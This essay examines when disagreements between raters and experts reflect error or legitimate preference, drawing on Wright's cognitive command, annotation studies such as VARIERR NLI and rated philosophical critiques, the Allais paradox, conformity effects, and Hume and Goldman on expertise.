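Davis (2015), in *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers*, defends a view he calls divergentism. On this view, two people can have all the relevant information, use the same standards and disagree about the same proposition without either being epistemically at fault, even though one of them is mistaken. Davis attributes the view to Wright's earlier work and thinks Wright gave it up too soon. Hu (2020), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, defends a similar position, on which both parties follow the norm for forming beliefs but one believes something false. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* argues that people who believe in moral facts can allow for faultless disagreement in the same way.

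Divergentism fits disagreements about science better than disagreements about taste. Two scientists can follow good methods and arrive at conflicting theories, and if they cannot run the experiment that would settle the matter, the one who is wrong is not at fault. It is harder to explain how someone could have all the relevant information about rhubarb, including its taste, and still be wrong about whether it is delicious.

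### Whether every subject passes the test

Williamson objected in 1994 that cognitive command is trivial. If "rhubarb is disgusting" and "rhubarb is delicious" were both true, rhubarb would be both disgusting and delicious, which he takes to be impossible. At least one of the two opinions must therefore be untrue, and people can know this a priori about any such dispute.

Wright replied the same year, in a contribution to *Critical notices* (Moser, Ingram and colleagues, 1994). Part of his reply is the point about logic that he developed in 2006. A subject has cognitive command only if there is an a priori guarantee that someone has fallen short, and without classical logic, showing that the opinions can't both be true doesn't provide that guarantee. The reply is coherent, but it requires giving up part of classical logic. Most people rely on that logic without hesitation, and few developers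 would give up part of it to avoid finding fault in a disagreement about desserts.

His other point is more persuasive. Where the truth can't be hidden from people, an untrue opinion must have a flawed basis, and someone who knew how the person had reached it could recognise the flaw without having a view about rhubarb. Anyone who claims that a dispute about taste must involve a flaw therefore has to explain what it could be. This doesn't block the proof, as Wright's later version of it shows, but it suggests a practical form of the test. Reviewers can ask whether someone with no opinion on the conclusion could find a flaw in how either person reached it. Such a person could find the wrong digit in a disputed tip, but there may be no flaw to find in a dispute about rhubarb.

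If A accepts a claim and B rejects it on the same evidence, one of them also seems to have misjudged what the evidence supports, which is a shortcoming. Permissivists reject this because they think the same evidence can allow both conclusions. In matters of taste, the two people have different grounds, since A's ground for calling rhubarb delicious is that A enjoys it, and B doesn't.

Williamson also suggested a stricter version in correspondence, on which believing what one doesn't know is a shortcoming. Both parties to a dispute over a borderline shade would then fall short, because neither can know its colour. Wright answers that such a demanding standard has little to recommend it. He seems right, at least for raters, who like doctors and jurors often have to form a view without knowing that it is true. If every such view counted as a shortcoming, the test couldn't distinguish careful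 raters from careless ones. Williamson's standard is more reasonable as a limit on confidence, since a rater who marks a borderline shade as "clearly red" has claimed too much.

Logic alone can also reveal some mistakes about taste. Anyone who accepts "rhubarb is delicious and rhubarb is not delicious" is mistaken. This would be a problem if the test applied to one claim at a time, because the contradiction would pass although simpler claims about rhubarb seem to fail. Wright's definition avoids the problem by covering a whole area of discussion and requiring every dispute in it to involve a shortcoming unless vagueness explains the dispute. Raters can still make errors of this sort. Someone who ranks one joke above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first has made a mistake if the question each time was simply which was funnier, even though any one of those rankings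 could have been a matter of taste.

### Four ratings of one answer

Applying the test to whole subjects assumes that people can tell where one subject ends and another begins. In *Warrant and Objectivity*, a 2007 thesis on Wright's work, Barton doubts that this is easy. A biology teacher doesn't need to know French, but the sciences soon require mathematics. Subjects are like mountains in a range, where the peaks can be counted but no clear lines separate the mountains. Rating an answer to a moral question involves several subjects without clear boundaries between them.

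Suppose a user promised a dying friend that they would spend some money on a memorial bench, and now wants to give the money to a hospital instead. Nobody else knows about the promise. A model answers: "Acts that make someone worse off are wrong. Breaking this promise makes nobody worse off. So breaking it is not wrong." A rater and an expert might disagree about four things.

**Whether the conclusion follows.** The conclusion doesn't follow, because acts could be wrong for other reasons. The same form of argument would show that a dog isn't an animal, since cats are animals and a dog isn't a cat. If the rater and the expert understand the sentences the same way and disagree about whether the last one follows from the others, one of them has made a mistake. This rating passes the test, except where a step depends on a disputed rule of logic. An intuitionist and a classical logician could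 disagree about whether Wright's proof shows that A or B is mistaken, and developers would have to say which logic they wanted raters to use.

**Whether an objection is relevant.** The objection that people can be harmed after their death directly challenges the argument's second sentence, so a rater who calls it irrelevant has misread either the objection or the argument. Another objection is that if everyone broke such promises, the dying could trust nobody. This is clearly relevant if the user wants a general rule, but less clearly if the user is asking about this one act. Raters who read the question differently may then disagree because the task is underspecified. Wright also exempts disagreements about borderline cases, which arise because no precise degree of connection makes an objection relevant. In most other disputes about relevance, one party is at fault.

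**How much an intuition should count.** Many people feel that breaking the promise is wrong even if it harms nobody. A rater can make errors about this feeling, such as assuming that everyone shares it. A strong intuition can also deserve no weight when there is a proof against it, as in the Linda problem. But two people who know all this may still disagree about whether the feeling is a good enough reason to reject the principle that only harmful acts are wrong. Nobody has shown a priori that one of them must be at fault, so this rating doesn't pass the test. This doesn't prove that such disagreements are faultless, and a defender of uniqueness would say that the evidence determines how much weight the feeling deserves.

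Wright treats the claim that there are living things elsewhere in the solar system as factual. But he thinks the claim that belief in life elsewhere in the universe is justified might belong with claims like "snails are delicious". Kölbel also lists probability and the justification of beliefs as possible topics of faultless disagreement. If they are right, two people could disagree about how strong an argument is without either being at fault, even when its conclusion is plainly true or false.

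When a rater finds an answer's tone cold and an expert finds it suitably sober, their disagreement is closest to the rhubarb case and most clearly fails the test. Wright's conditions for withdrawing a claim about taste still apply. A rater who would call the same answer warm tomorrow, or who is irritable after reading 200 others, has a poor basis for saying that it is cold. Developers can also make part of the question checkable by requiring, for instance, a sentence of sympathy whenever a user mentions a death.

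When developers ask only which of two answers is better, a rater has to combine all of these judgments in one label. Suppose one answer is valid but curt, and the other is sympathetic but contains the invalid argument. The expert prefers the valid one. The rater doesn't notice the fallacy and scores the answers out of ten.

| | Reasoning | Tone | Total if tone counts once | Total if tone counts twice |
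|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, curt answer | 8 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Invalid, sympathetic answer, as the rater scores it | 8 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| The same answer after the rater sees the fallacy | 3 | 8 | 11 | 19 |

If tone counts once, seeing the fallacy changes the rater's choice, so the disagreement with the expert was an error. If tone counts twice, the rater prefers the sympathetic answer even after seeing the fallacy. The rater has made the same mistake about logic, but it didn't cause the disagreement, which is about how much tone should matter. Unless the instructions settle that, we can't assume that either person is at fault. A single rating can therefore involve both an error and a difference of preference, so sorting tasks into factual and subjective ones would not separate the two.

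### Being wrong without being to blame

Getting an answer wrong doesn't necessarily mean reasoning badly, and bad reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer. Wright's example is Mr Magoo, a cartoon character who can hardly see the road but may be right that no traffic is coming. Someone adding up a bill can also make two mistakes that cancel out.

In the screening example, a positive result meant roughly a 9% chance of disease. Suppose developers ask raters what that chance is and give them a sheet with the figures.

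| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Careful rater | Calculates 9% from the correct figures | Calculates about 50% from a sheet that misprints the false-alarm rate as 0.9% instead of 9% |
| Careless rater | Guesses 9% | Assumes that a test which catches 90% of cases must be right 90% of the time |

The rater with the misprinted sheet has done everything the developers could ask. If the false-alarm rate were the printed 0.9%, testing 1,000 people would give about nine false alarms and nine true ones, so 50% would be the correct answer. But if this rater then prefers an answer of 50% to the true answer, the reward model learns to score the false answer higher. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the choice, so a careful rater's false label does as much damage as a careless rater's.

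Divergentism therefore gives developers no reason to keep a label they know is false. If Davis is right, the person who gave the label may be epistemically blameless, but one of the two parties is still wrong. On Kölbel's and Wright's accounts of taste, however, there may be no faulty label to remove.

How a rater reached one label still helps predict the next. The rater who guessed 9% did no harm on this question but will probably get many similar ones wrong. The careful rater needs only a corrected sheet. If the experts had worked from the misprinted sheet and the rater had the right figures, the answer key would contain the false label, and the rater would be right to disagree with it.

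## Do disagreements survive explanation and discussion?

Letting a rater and an expert exchange reasons is one way to find out why they disagree. A disagreement that disappears probably came from an error or a misreading of the task, while one that remains is more likely to reflect a difference of preference. For example, a rater who calculated the wrong risk from a misprinted sheet will probably change the answer on seeing the correct figures, but someone who dislikes rhubarb can listen to every argument in its favour and dislike it as much as before.

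The three views predict different outcomes. If reasoning has right answers that people can recognise once someone points them out, discussion should lead careful people to agree on most questions. Permissivists expect some disagreements to last however carefully people discuss them. If answers are right or wrong only by a stated standard, people should come to agree on what each standard implies but may still disagree about which one to use.

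### Annotators who reject their own labels

*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt to separate error from real variation. Its task was natural language inference, in which an annotator reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). Its 500 items came from a collection on which earlier annotators had disagreed, even though the task seems to have right answers.

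Four annotators labelled the items and wrote a sentence explaining each label. They could give an item more than one label, and they produced 1,933 explained labels. At least a month later, each annotator judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when annotators disagree as much as chance would predict. An alpha of 0.35 therefore means about 65% as much disagreement as chance would predict.

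| Labels included | Explained labels | Krippendorff's alpha | Different labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,933 | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| Only those that their own author still accepted | 1,712 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Only those that at least two of the other three annotators accepted | 1,601 | 0.69 | 1.28 |

The rise to 0.50 is the better evidence of error, because raters decided for themselves which of their own labels to drop, without an expert overruling them. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label on an item as an error if none of the raters who explained it still accepted their own explanation. By this rule, 129 of the 878 item-label pairs (about 15%) were errors.

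The rise to 0.69 is harder to interpret. Suppose one annotator reads an item correctly and the other three make the same mistake. If those three then reject the correct label, agreement on that item becomes perfect. Removing labels that a majority rejects will usually increase agreement whether or not the majority is right.

Some disagreement survived both self-review and peer review. An item can have at most three labels, so an average of 1.50 labels per item after raters reviewed their own labels means that at least 125 of the 500 items still had more than one. After peer review, the minimum is 71. The remaining disagreements could come from sentences with two reasonable readings, or from mistakes that nobody caught.

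These numbers matter to researchers who want to preserve every annotator's perspective. In *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026) trained a model to predict each of the four annotators' labels and explanations, and treated the explanations as expressions of that annotator's perspective. Their version of the data has 1,891 explained labels on 488 items, but the annotators confirmed only 1,712 of their own labels on the full 500. The smaller version therefore includes at least 179 labels that the annotators did not stand by, and the model learns to reproduce these mistakes as if they were perspectives.

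### The price of a newspaper insert

One item shows that an author's second thoughts can differ from the judgment of peers. Its premise is that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each preprint, an advertising insert printed in advance, because marginal costs are very low. The annotators had to decide what this implies about the claim that preprints can cost as much as $5.

| Label and explanation | Author's later verdict | Verdict of the other three |
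|---|---|---|
| Entailment: $5 for a piece of newspaper | Reject | All reject |
| Neutral: the premise gives only how low the price may be | Accept | All accept |
| Neutral: the premise doesn't give the maximum price | Accept | All accept |
| Contradiction: the premise gives 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | Reject | Two accept, one rejects |

Neutral is correct, since knowing the lowest price doesn't settle what the highest price is. The rater who had chosen contradiction apparently saw this on a second reading and withdrew the label. Two of the other three raters accepted the contradiction label, so the peer test keeps a mistake that the rater who made it had withdrawn.

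One of those two had written that the maximum price was missing, but then approved an explanation that was wrong for that very reason. This may be because the second round asked annotators whether an explanation made sense for the label, and a person can think a reason makes sense without thinking it correct. A developer who wants peers to catch errors would do better to ask whether the explanation shows that the label is right.

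### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) chose subjects where nobody can look up the answer, such as ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of mind. They thought that people who disagree about whether a moral theory is true might still agree about whether a particular objection to it is good. Six people rated 951 critiques of 442 positions. Cooper rated all but five, and the other raters each rated between 25 and 211.

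Raters give each critique several scores from 0 to 1. Centrality measures how much the position depends on the claims the critique attacks, strength measures how far the critique refutes them, and correctness is the proportion of the critique that is true. Clarity measures how well a careful reader can determine its meaning. Raters also record irrelevant material and whether the critique sticks to one issue, and then give an overall score.

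In one example, someone claims to have derived an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers think impossible:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought, as a matter of morality, to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought, as a matter of morality, to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid, and its author says that both premises only describe facts. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. The first premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia thinks, and a person can accept it while believing that Bertie should stay single, just as historians can report the moral beliefs of people they consider monstrous.

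Another critique locates the "ought" in the second premise. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then whenever she believes that someone ought to do something, they ought to do it, which is a moral claim. The same experts gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, gave the first critique 0.9 because it judged that the first premise introduces moral content through what Aunt Dahlia believes. The model confused mentioning a moral claim with making one. A rater who did the same would be making an error that a reviewer could locate in a single line, although the wider question of whether an "ought" can follow from an "is" remains open.

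### Seven or eight hours on 52 critiques

Cooper and colleagues also tested whether discussion makes raters agree more. Four people rated 52 critiques of 19 positions without seeing one another's scores. A fifth rated the first 43 critiques, and a sixth rated the first 23. They then met twice, for seven or eight hours in total, had some further discussion in writing, and revised their ratings.

To measure the distance between two ratings of a reasonably clear critique, they take the absolute difference on each score and add the differences up with these weights:

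0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × correctness + 0.1 × clarity + 0.05 × irrelevant material + 0.05 × single issue

The distance measure multiplies centrality by strength because it is often unclear whether a critique attacks a minor claim successfully or a major claim unsuccessfully. By this measure, Claude's rating of the first Aunt Dahlia critique is 0.73 away from Cooper's, with 0.45 coming from the overall score, 0.18 from centrality times strength and 0.10 from correctness. The next table gives the average distance from the group's average final rating.

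| | Critiques rated by all six | All 52 critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Raters before discussion | 0.064 to 0.149 | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Raters after discussion | 0.044 to 0.065 | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.153 | 0.169 |

The raters ended up much closer together, but discussion may not be the main reason. Before the meetings, and before she had seen anyone else's scores, Cooper rechecked most of her own ratings, which reduced her distance from the eventual average from 0.123 to 0.077. The raters' final distances were between 0.058 and 0.069, so if hers was in that range, rechecking accounts for at least 70% of the total reduction in her distance. She could also consult ratings from language models while she rechecked, but thought they helped little compared with the rechecking itself.

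Even if raters are close to the group's average, that doesn't show the average is right. Each person's own rating is part of the average, which makes everyone look a little closer to the group. If one of four raters differs from the average of the other three by 0.4, that rater is only 0.3 from the average of all four.

The reasons for the large initial disagreements are more informative than the size of the gaps between scores. Disagreements about correctness often arose because someone had estimated the proportion of true claims by eye and got it wrong. Those were errors, and the raters usually resolved them easily. More often, raters had read a position or critique differently, or had different ideas of how much detail a critique needs before it refutes anything. In one case elsewhere in the dataset, a critique relied on the view that an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person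 worse off. Many people find this view attractive at first, but philosophers know serious objections to it. The instructions didn't specify whether the critique should get credit for the view's initial appeal or lose marks for the objections, so two careful raters could give different scores without either having made an error.

Smaller differences in the middle of the scale, such as strengths of 0.5 and 0.7, sometimes reflected no underlying disagreement that discussion could uncover. Wright's test of cognitive command exempts this kind of vagueness, and developers should probably not treat such a gap as either an error or a preference.

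### What was left after the meetings

Nearly every large disagreement shrank until no two raters were more than 0.3 apart. In one case, raters who held opposite views of a critique's conclusion came to agree closely on its strength. This is good evidence that people can judge an argument separately from its conclusion, as the first of the three views predicts.

Three disagreements stayed large. One was about interpretation, and the raters continued to find each other's readings implausible.

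Another disagreement was over a critique of the claim that poverty doesn't reduce anyone's freedom, because only active interference by other people can do that. The critique compares a person born without legs with one whose government removes their legs at birth. Its objection is that it would be odd to call only the second unfree. Raters' overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling they found the comparison.

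The last example was a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters disagreed about whether anyone proposing this would already have taken the objection into account.

Only the disagreement about freedom looks much like a difference of preference, and even that one is partly factual. Under the rubric, raters judge claims about what is intuitive by combining their own reaction with a guess about the average person's, and a survey could show that the guess was wrong. The other two disagreements might have disappeared if the position had been clearer or the rubric had included instructions for handling objections that everybody knows. So a disagreement that lasts through hours of honest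 discussion isn't necessarily a difference of preference, since it may last because the task is underspecified.

Four of the six raters co-wrote the paper, and they had their own rubric. People with the same training and vocabulary may be more likely to converge than strangers. A permissivist could say that these raters already had similar standards for weighing arguments, and that discussion only helped them apply those standards consistently. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results.

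The highest-ranked models in the original paper date from 2025, and newer ones do better. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes an enlarged dataset of 1,461 critiques. Epoch AI explains that the main score is now 100 times the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average. The estimated ceiling is about 85 because the experts' ratings are noisy. In August 2026, the best models were still well below it.

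An older measure counts how often a model puts two critiques in the wrong order, with more weight on pairs that the experts rated far apart. GPT-5 had an error of 0.080 in 2025, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports 0.050 for the newer Claude Opus 4.8, but on a small set of critiques, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Other models also make mistakes like Claude Opus 4's about Aunt Dahlia. In one test in the same work, a smaller model, Qwen 3.6-27B, gave a rating of 0.9 or higher to 29% of the model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower.

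### Who accepts Savage's axiom?

In decision theory, people can disagree with a rule and go on disagreeing after they have heard the case for it. The best-known example is the independence axiom of the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage held that if two options have the same outcome in some circumstances, that outcome should not affect the choice between them.

The economist Maurice Allais attacked the axiom in 1953 with a problem roughly like this. Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and a person chooses first between A and B, then between C and D.

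| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A and D. But A and B have the same outcome for tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. Without that last column, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so by Savage's axiom anyone who prefers A should also prefer C. Expected utility leads to the same conclusion. If u is the value that a person puts on each outcome, then A's advantage over B is

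0.11 × u($1 million) − 0.10 × u($5 million) − 0.01 × u(nothing)

and C's advantage over D is exactly the same expression. No way of valuing money can make A better than B and D better than C.

Savage first chose the options that correspond to A and D. After setting out the tickets in a table like this one, he changed his second choice and felt that he had corrected an error. Allais thought that choosing both A and D was perfectly sensible. Option A guarantees a fortune, and a person who takes B might lose it for a slightly better prospect. Someone choosing between C and D will probably get nothing either way, so it makes sense to accept a slightly smaller chance of a much larger prize.

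Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage's axiom once they understood it. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), they gave students problems of this kind together with written arguments for and against the axiom. Violations persisted among students who had read the case for it. The sample was small and no real money was at stake, but almost half a century later, economists also found that explaining the axiom did not eliminate violations.

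If these students understood both arguments, their choices look like a difference of preference, because they agreed with Savage about the tickets and the prizes but cared about certainty in a way that his axiom rules out. It is hard to know whether they did understand. Slovic and Tversky discuss the idea that people accept the axiom more readily as they understand it better. This is plausible and fits Savage's own experience, but someone who relied on it too heavily could dismiss every refusal as a failure to understand, and then no result could count against the axiom. Researchers need a test of understanding that doesn't depend on the person's choice, such as asking people to explain the argument they reject.

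### Breaking a rule one has endorsed

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked people which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, and gave them a financial incentive to answer accurately. The participants then chose between lotteries. If someone's choices broke an axiom they had endorsed, the experimenters pointed out the conflict and let them reconsider. According to the notes published with the data, 224 people took part in a laboratory at Ohio State University and another 500 online.

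Many participants revised their choices to fit the axioms. Nielsen and Rehbeck wrote "a majority" in a 2019 draft but "many" in the published abstract, so the share is less clear from these summaries. In the draft, they concluded that most violations in their sample were mistakes. In the shorter online experiment, mistakes were also correlated with response times and measures of cognition, which supports treating them as something other than taste.

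Nielsen and Rehbeck offered participants control rules alongside the six axioms, presumably to check whether they would endorse any rule that sounded official. They report in a table in the online appendix that 60.0% of participants chose all six axioms and 64.5% chose none of the control rules. Most participants were therefore selective, but more than a third endorsed at least one control rule, so participants did not always think carefully before endorsing a rule.

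Slovic and Tversky tested whether people accept a rule that someone else defends, and their students kept the choices that violated it. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied people who had already accepted a rule and then broken it, and many of them changed their choices to follow it. The results seem to conflict only if this difference is ignored. Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment can't show that someone who sides with Allais and never endorses independence is mistaken, because that person has no inconsistency to revise.

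Other differences between the experiments would also have made Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants more likely to bring their choices into line with the axioms. Slovic and Tversky's students read a respectable defence of breaking the independence axiom, and Allais had designed the original problem to make breaking it attractive. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, independence was only one of six axioms, and the conflict came from the participant's own answers. Pointing out a contradiction also hints that the person should remove it, and changing a lottery choice is an easy way to do that.

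Yet a person who endorses the independence axiom in the abstract and then meets Allais's problem could reasonably decide that the axiom was the mistake, rather than the lottery choice. Nelson Goodman's account of justification allows this. A person who revises their answers had an error somewhere in the first set, by their own standards. Whether the error was the axiom or the choice depends on what they keep after thinking about both.

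For raters, the two results suggest that accepting the standard matters more than the amount of explanation. Raters who say that answers should follow expected-utility theory, but then prefer one that breaks it, will often treat the conflict as a mistake, while raters who never accepted the theory may keep the same preference even after reading a good argument for it.

### Giving way and digging in

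People also change their minds for reasons unrelated to the argument. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants matched the lengths of lines after hearing several actors all choose the same wrong line. They went along with the group about a third of the time, and much less often when they wrote their answers in private. A junior rater discussing a label with a professor may feel similar pressure. Tired raters may concede just to finish, and raters with no settled view may adopt whichever position they heard last.

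People can also hold on to mistakes, as some of Wason's participants did even after the experimenters uncovered a card that broke the rule. A rater who has defended a label in front of colleagues has more reason to keep defending it.

Suppose that 60 of 100 disagreements with experts are errors and 40 are differences of preference. The table shows what a researcher could conclude from discussion if raters gave up each kind at different rates.

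| | Errors given up | Preferences given up | Errors among divergences that disappear | Preferences among divergences that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open discussion | 80% | 10% | 92% | 75% |
| Raters defer to experts | 80% | 60% | 67% | 57% |
| Raters defend their labels | 30% | 10% | 82% | 46% |

With open discussion, a change of mind is good evidence that the divergence was an error, and a disagreement that persists is good evidence of a preference. If raters tend to defer to the experts, a change of mind is weak evidence of error, because 60% of all divergences were errors to begin with and the figure rises only to 67% among those that raters abandon. If raters tend to resist changing their minds, most of the divergences that survive discussion are errors, so treating them as preferences would usually be wrong.

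Weber-Genzel and colleagues guarded well against annotators deferring to one another. The annotators were master's students and the paper's first author, presumably the 33-year-old postdoc listed by Sarumi and colleagues, so status could have affected a face-to-face discussion. But they saw one another's labels without names, worked in different weeks and never had to reach a joint decision. The month's gap also made them less likely to recognise an explanation as their own and feel bound to defend it.

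Fatigue is a greater concern in that study. Each annotator spent about 15 hours judging 1,933 explanations, or roughly 28 seconds each, including the time to read the premise. That is enough time to notice an obvious mistake but perhaps not a subtle one, which may help explain why two people approved the mistake about newspaper prices. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the items again without seeing anyone's reasons, so there is no way to tell how many labels the explanations changed and how many the annotators would have corrected anyway.

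Stubbornness is difficult to measure without knowing the right answers. Peers rejected 118 of the explanations for neutral labels, but the writers of those explanations still accepted 92 of them. The writers may have been stubborn, or the peers may have been wrong. The two groups may also have applied different thresholds, as Maya and Tom did when they read the drug trial. "Neutral" is the right label only if the premise leaves enough doubt, and the task doesn't specify how much is enough.

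Cooper and colleagues relied more on the raters' discipline. They hid other people's scores until everyone had given a first rating, kept the original ratings on file, and told raters to change a score only for reasons to do with the argument, never because others disagreed. Such instructions are hard to enforce in a meeting of coauthors. Still, the three disagreements that remained after discussion suggest that raters felt able to keep their scores, and Cooper had made most of her corrections before the meetings.

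To find out how often errors survive discussion, researchers can include questions with known answers. Tversky and Kahneman in effect did this with their physicians, none of whom defended the mistake. That result is encouraging, but a short proof was enough to show the mistake. No comparable figure exists for weak objections to a moral theory, where the explanation may be hard to follow. A disagreement that survives discussion may also still involve an error. The lasting split over Newcomb's problem can't be due to a simple slip, but one side may still be wrong.

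Who gets to reconsider also matters. In both studies of labels and arguments, everyone judged everyone else's work and could revise their own view. If developers show raters the experts' reasons but never show experts the raters' reasons, only the raters can change their minds, and every disagreement that disappears will look like a rater's error. In some cases, the rater may have been right and given way to a confident expert who had misread the question.

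## When experts have the authority to settle an answer

A rater who defers to an expert assumes that the expert has some authority over the answer. Experts can have that authority because they can detect the right answer or because they get to decide it. A radiologist who finds a fracture on an X-ray detects a break that would be there even if every radiologist in the hospital missed it. An editor who decides that a magazine will spell "email" without a hyphen makes that the right spelling for the magazine, so the editor can't be wrong about it in the way a radiologist can be wrong about a fracture.

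In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. We can similarly ask whether experts prefer an answer because it is better, or whether it is better because experts prefer it. If the answer's quality doesn't depend on what experts prefer, they can all be wrong, and a rater who disagrees may have noticed something they missed. Developers then need evidence that the experts are good at recognizing better answers. If the experts' preference is what makes an answer better, developers need a reason to let these people decide rather than others.

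### The key in the barrel

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher Hume gave certain judges a role close to the editor's. He thought that beauty belongs to people's feelings and not to objects, yet he found ranking the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton as absurd as claiming that a molehill is as high as Tenerife. He explained this by saying that some people are better placed to judge than others. A true judge has good sense and fine perception, has practised and made many comparisons, and is free of prejudice. For Hume, the joint verdict of such judges is the standard of taste.

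Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* to illustrate fine perception. Two men taste wine from a barrel. Both call it good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap at the bottom.

The key proves that the men detected leather and iron, but not that a trace of iron makes wine worse. For that, Hume has to rely on what experienced tasters enjoy. Experts who judge arguments often detect a feature and evaluate it at the same time. Finding a hidden premise is like tasting the iron, while deciding how much the premise weakens the argument is more like deciding how much the iron spoils the wine. The two men's reports differed, but both were right because each man noticed a fault the other had missed. Two experts who criticise an answer for different reasons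 may likewise both be correct.

Hume's account looks circular if good books are those that true judges like and true judges are those who like good books. He replies that whether a person has good sense or is free of prejudice is a question of fact, which people can investigate without first agreeing about any book. A critic's experience is easy to check, since anyone can find out how much the critic has read. Prejudice is harder to detect, especially when the investigators share it. Hume himself ranked John Bunyan as far below the essayist Joseph Addison as he ranked Ogilby below Milton. Many later critics have admired Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress*, so Hume may have mistaken the taste of his own circle for the verdict of true judges.

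Even true judges can't settle every disagreement. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume thinks no standard can decide between these preferences. But he thinks a critic is wrong to approve of only one kind of writing and condemn the rest. By the same reasoning, an expert may prefer terse answers but shouldn't mark a rater's preference for fuller ones as an error.

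The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* notes that Hume's old-fashioned vocabulary invites conflicting readings, and philosophers still dispute whether his judges detect beauty or determine what counts as beautiful. Whether experts detect or determine the right answer matters more for reasoning than for poetry. Given the objections to Stich and Nisbett's proposal, experts more plausibly detect whether an inference is sound than determine it. In the screening example, a statistician can detect that a positive result means a 9% chance of disease, but has no special ability to detect how bad a false alarm is. The patients who would have to live with false alarms have a better claim to settle that.

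### How a layperson can choose between experts

A developer who wants experts to detect right answers must first find good experts, usually without knowing enough about the subject to check their work. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can reasonably trust one expert over another when the two disagree. He defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions about it. Having more true beliefs than most people isn't enough, because most people might know almost nothing. He discusses five kinds of evidence a layperson could use to choose between experts. The last column of the table shows how each applies to subjects where nobody can check the experts' earlier answers.

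| Evidence | What it can reveal | Weakness where nobody can check past answers |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | One expert answers every objection and the other can't | A practised debater may only seem better informed |
| Agreement from other experts | Several people reached the conclusion separately | They may all have learned it from one source |
| Credentials and ratings | The expert has mastered what the field teaches | The field may teach mistakes |
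| Interests and biases | One expert has a reason to distort the answer | A bias that the whole field shares affects both experts |
| Track record | The expert has been right before | There is no record |

Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence. A layperson can judge some answers they couldn't have worked out themselves, because those answers become easy to check later. For example, few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in the next century, but anyone there on the day can look up and see. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that other people don't.

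Counting experts is less reliable than it looks. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each expert judges such claims correctly 80% of the time. If one expert accepts it, the probability rises to 80%. If a second expert accepts it independently, the probability rises to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. In general, the second expert's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

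P(second accepts, given that the first accepts and the claim is true) / P(second accepts, given that the first accepts and the claim is false)

If the second expert is a disciple who accepts whatever the first one does, both probabilities are 1 and the odds don't change. A thousand disciples would leave the probability at 80%. Goldman points out that an imperfect follower can also add nothing. For example, someone who follows the first expert only 40% of the time adds no evidence if that rate is the same for true and false claims. Experts who check each other's reasoning do add evidence, because they might have caught a mistake.

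Evidence about experts' interests is often easier to get. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A layperson can take this into account without understanding oncology.

Without a track record, credentials and the number of experts who agree are much weaker evidence that the experts are right. Astrologers have teachers, qualifications and many shared opinions, but none of this is evidence that their predictions come true. An engineering degree is better evidence of expertise because the bridges engineers build stay up. A layperson can still compare arguments and look for conflicts of interest, but a weak argument from an honest expert may be hard to recognise. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic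 than Goldman and recommends that laypeople stop trying to decide between conflicting experts in this way. Developers can't always follow that advice because they need a label, but they can record that the experts disagreed.

Goldman mentions mental health professionals as a group whose credentials may exceed their expertise. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1994 that they had much less scientific support for their judgments than their qualifications suggested.

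### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

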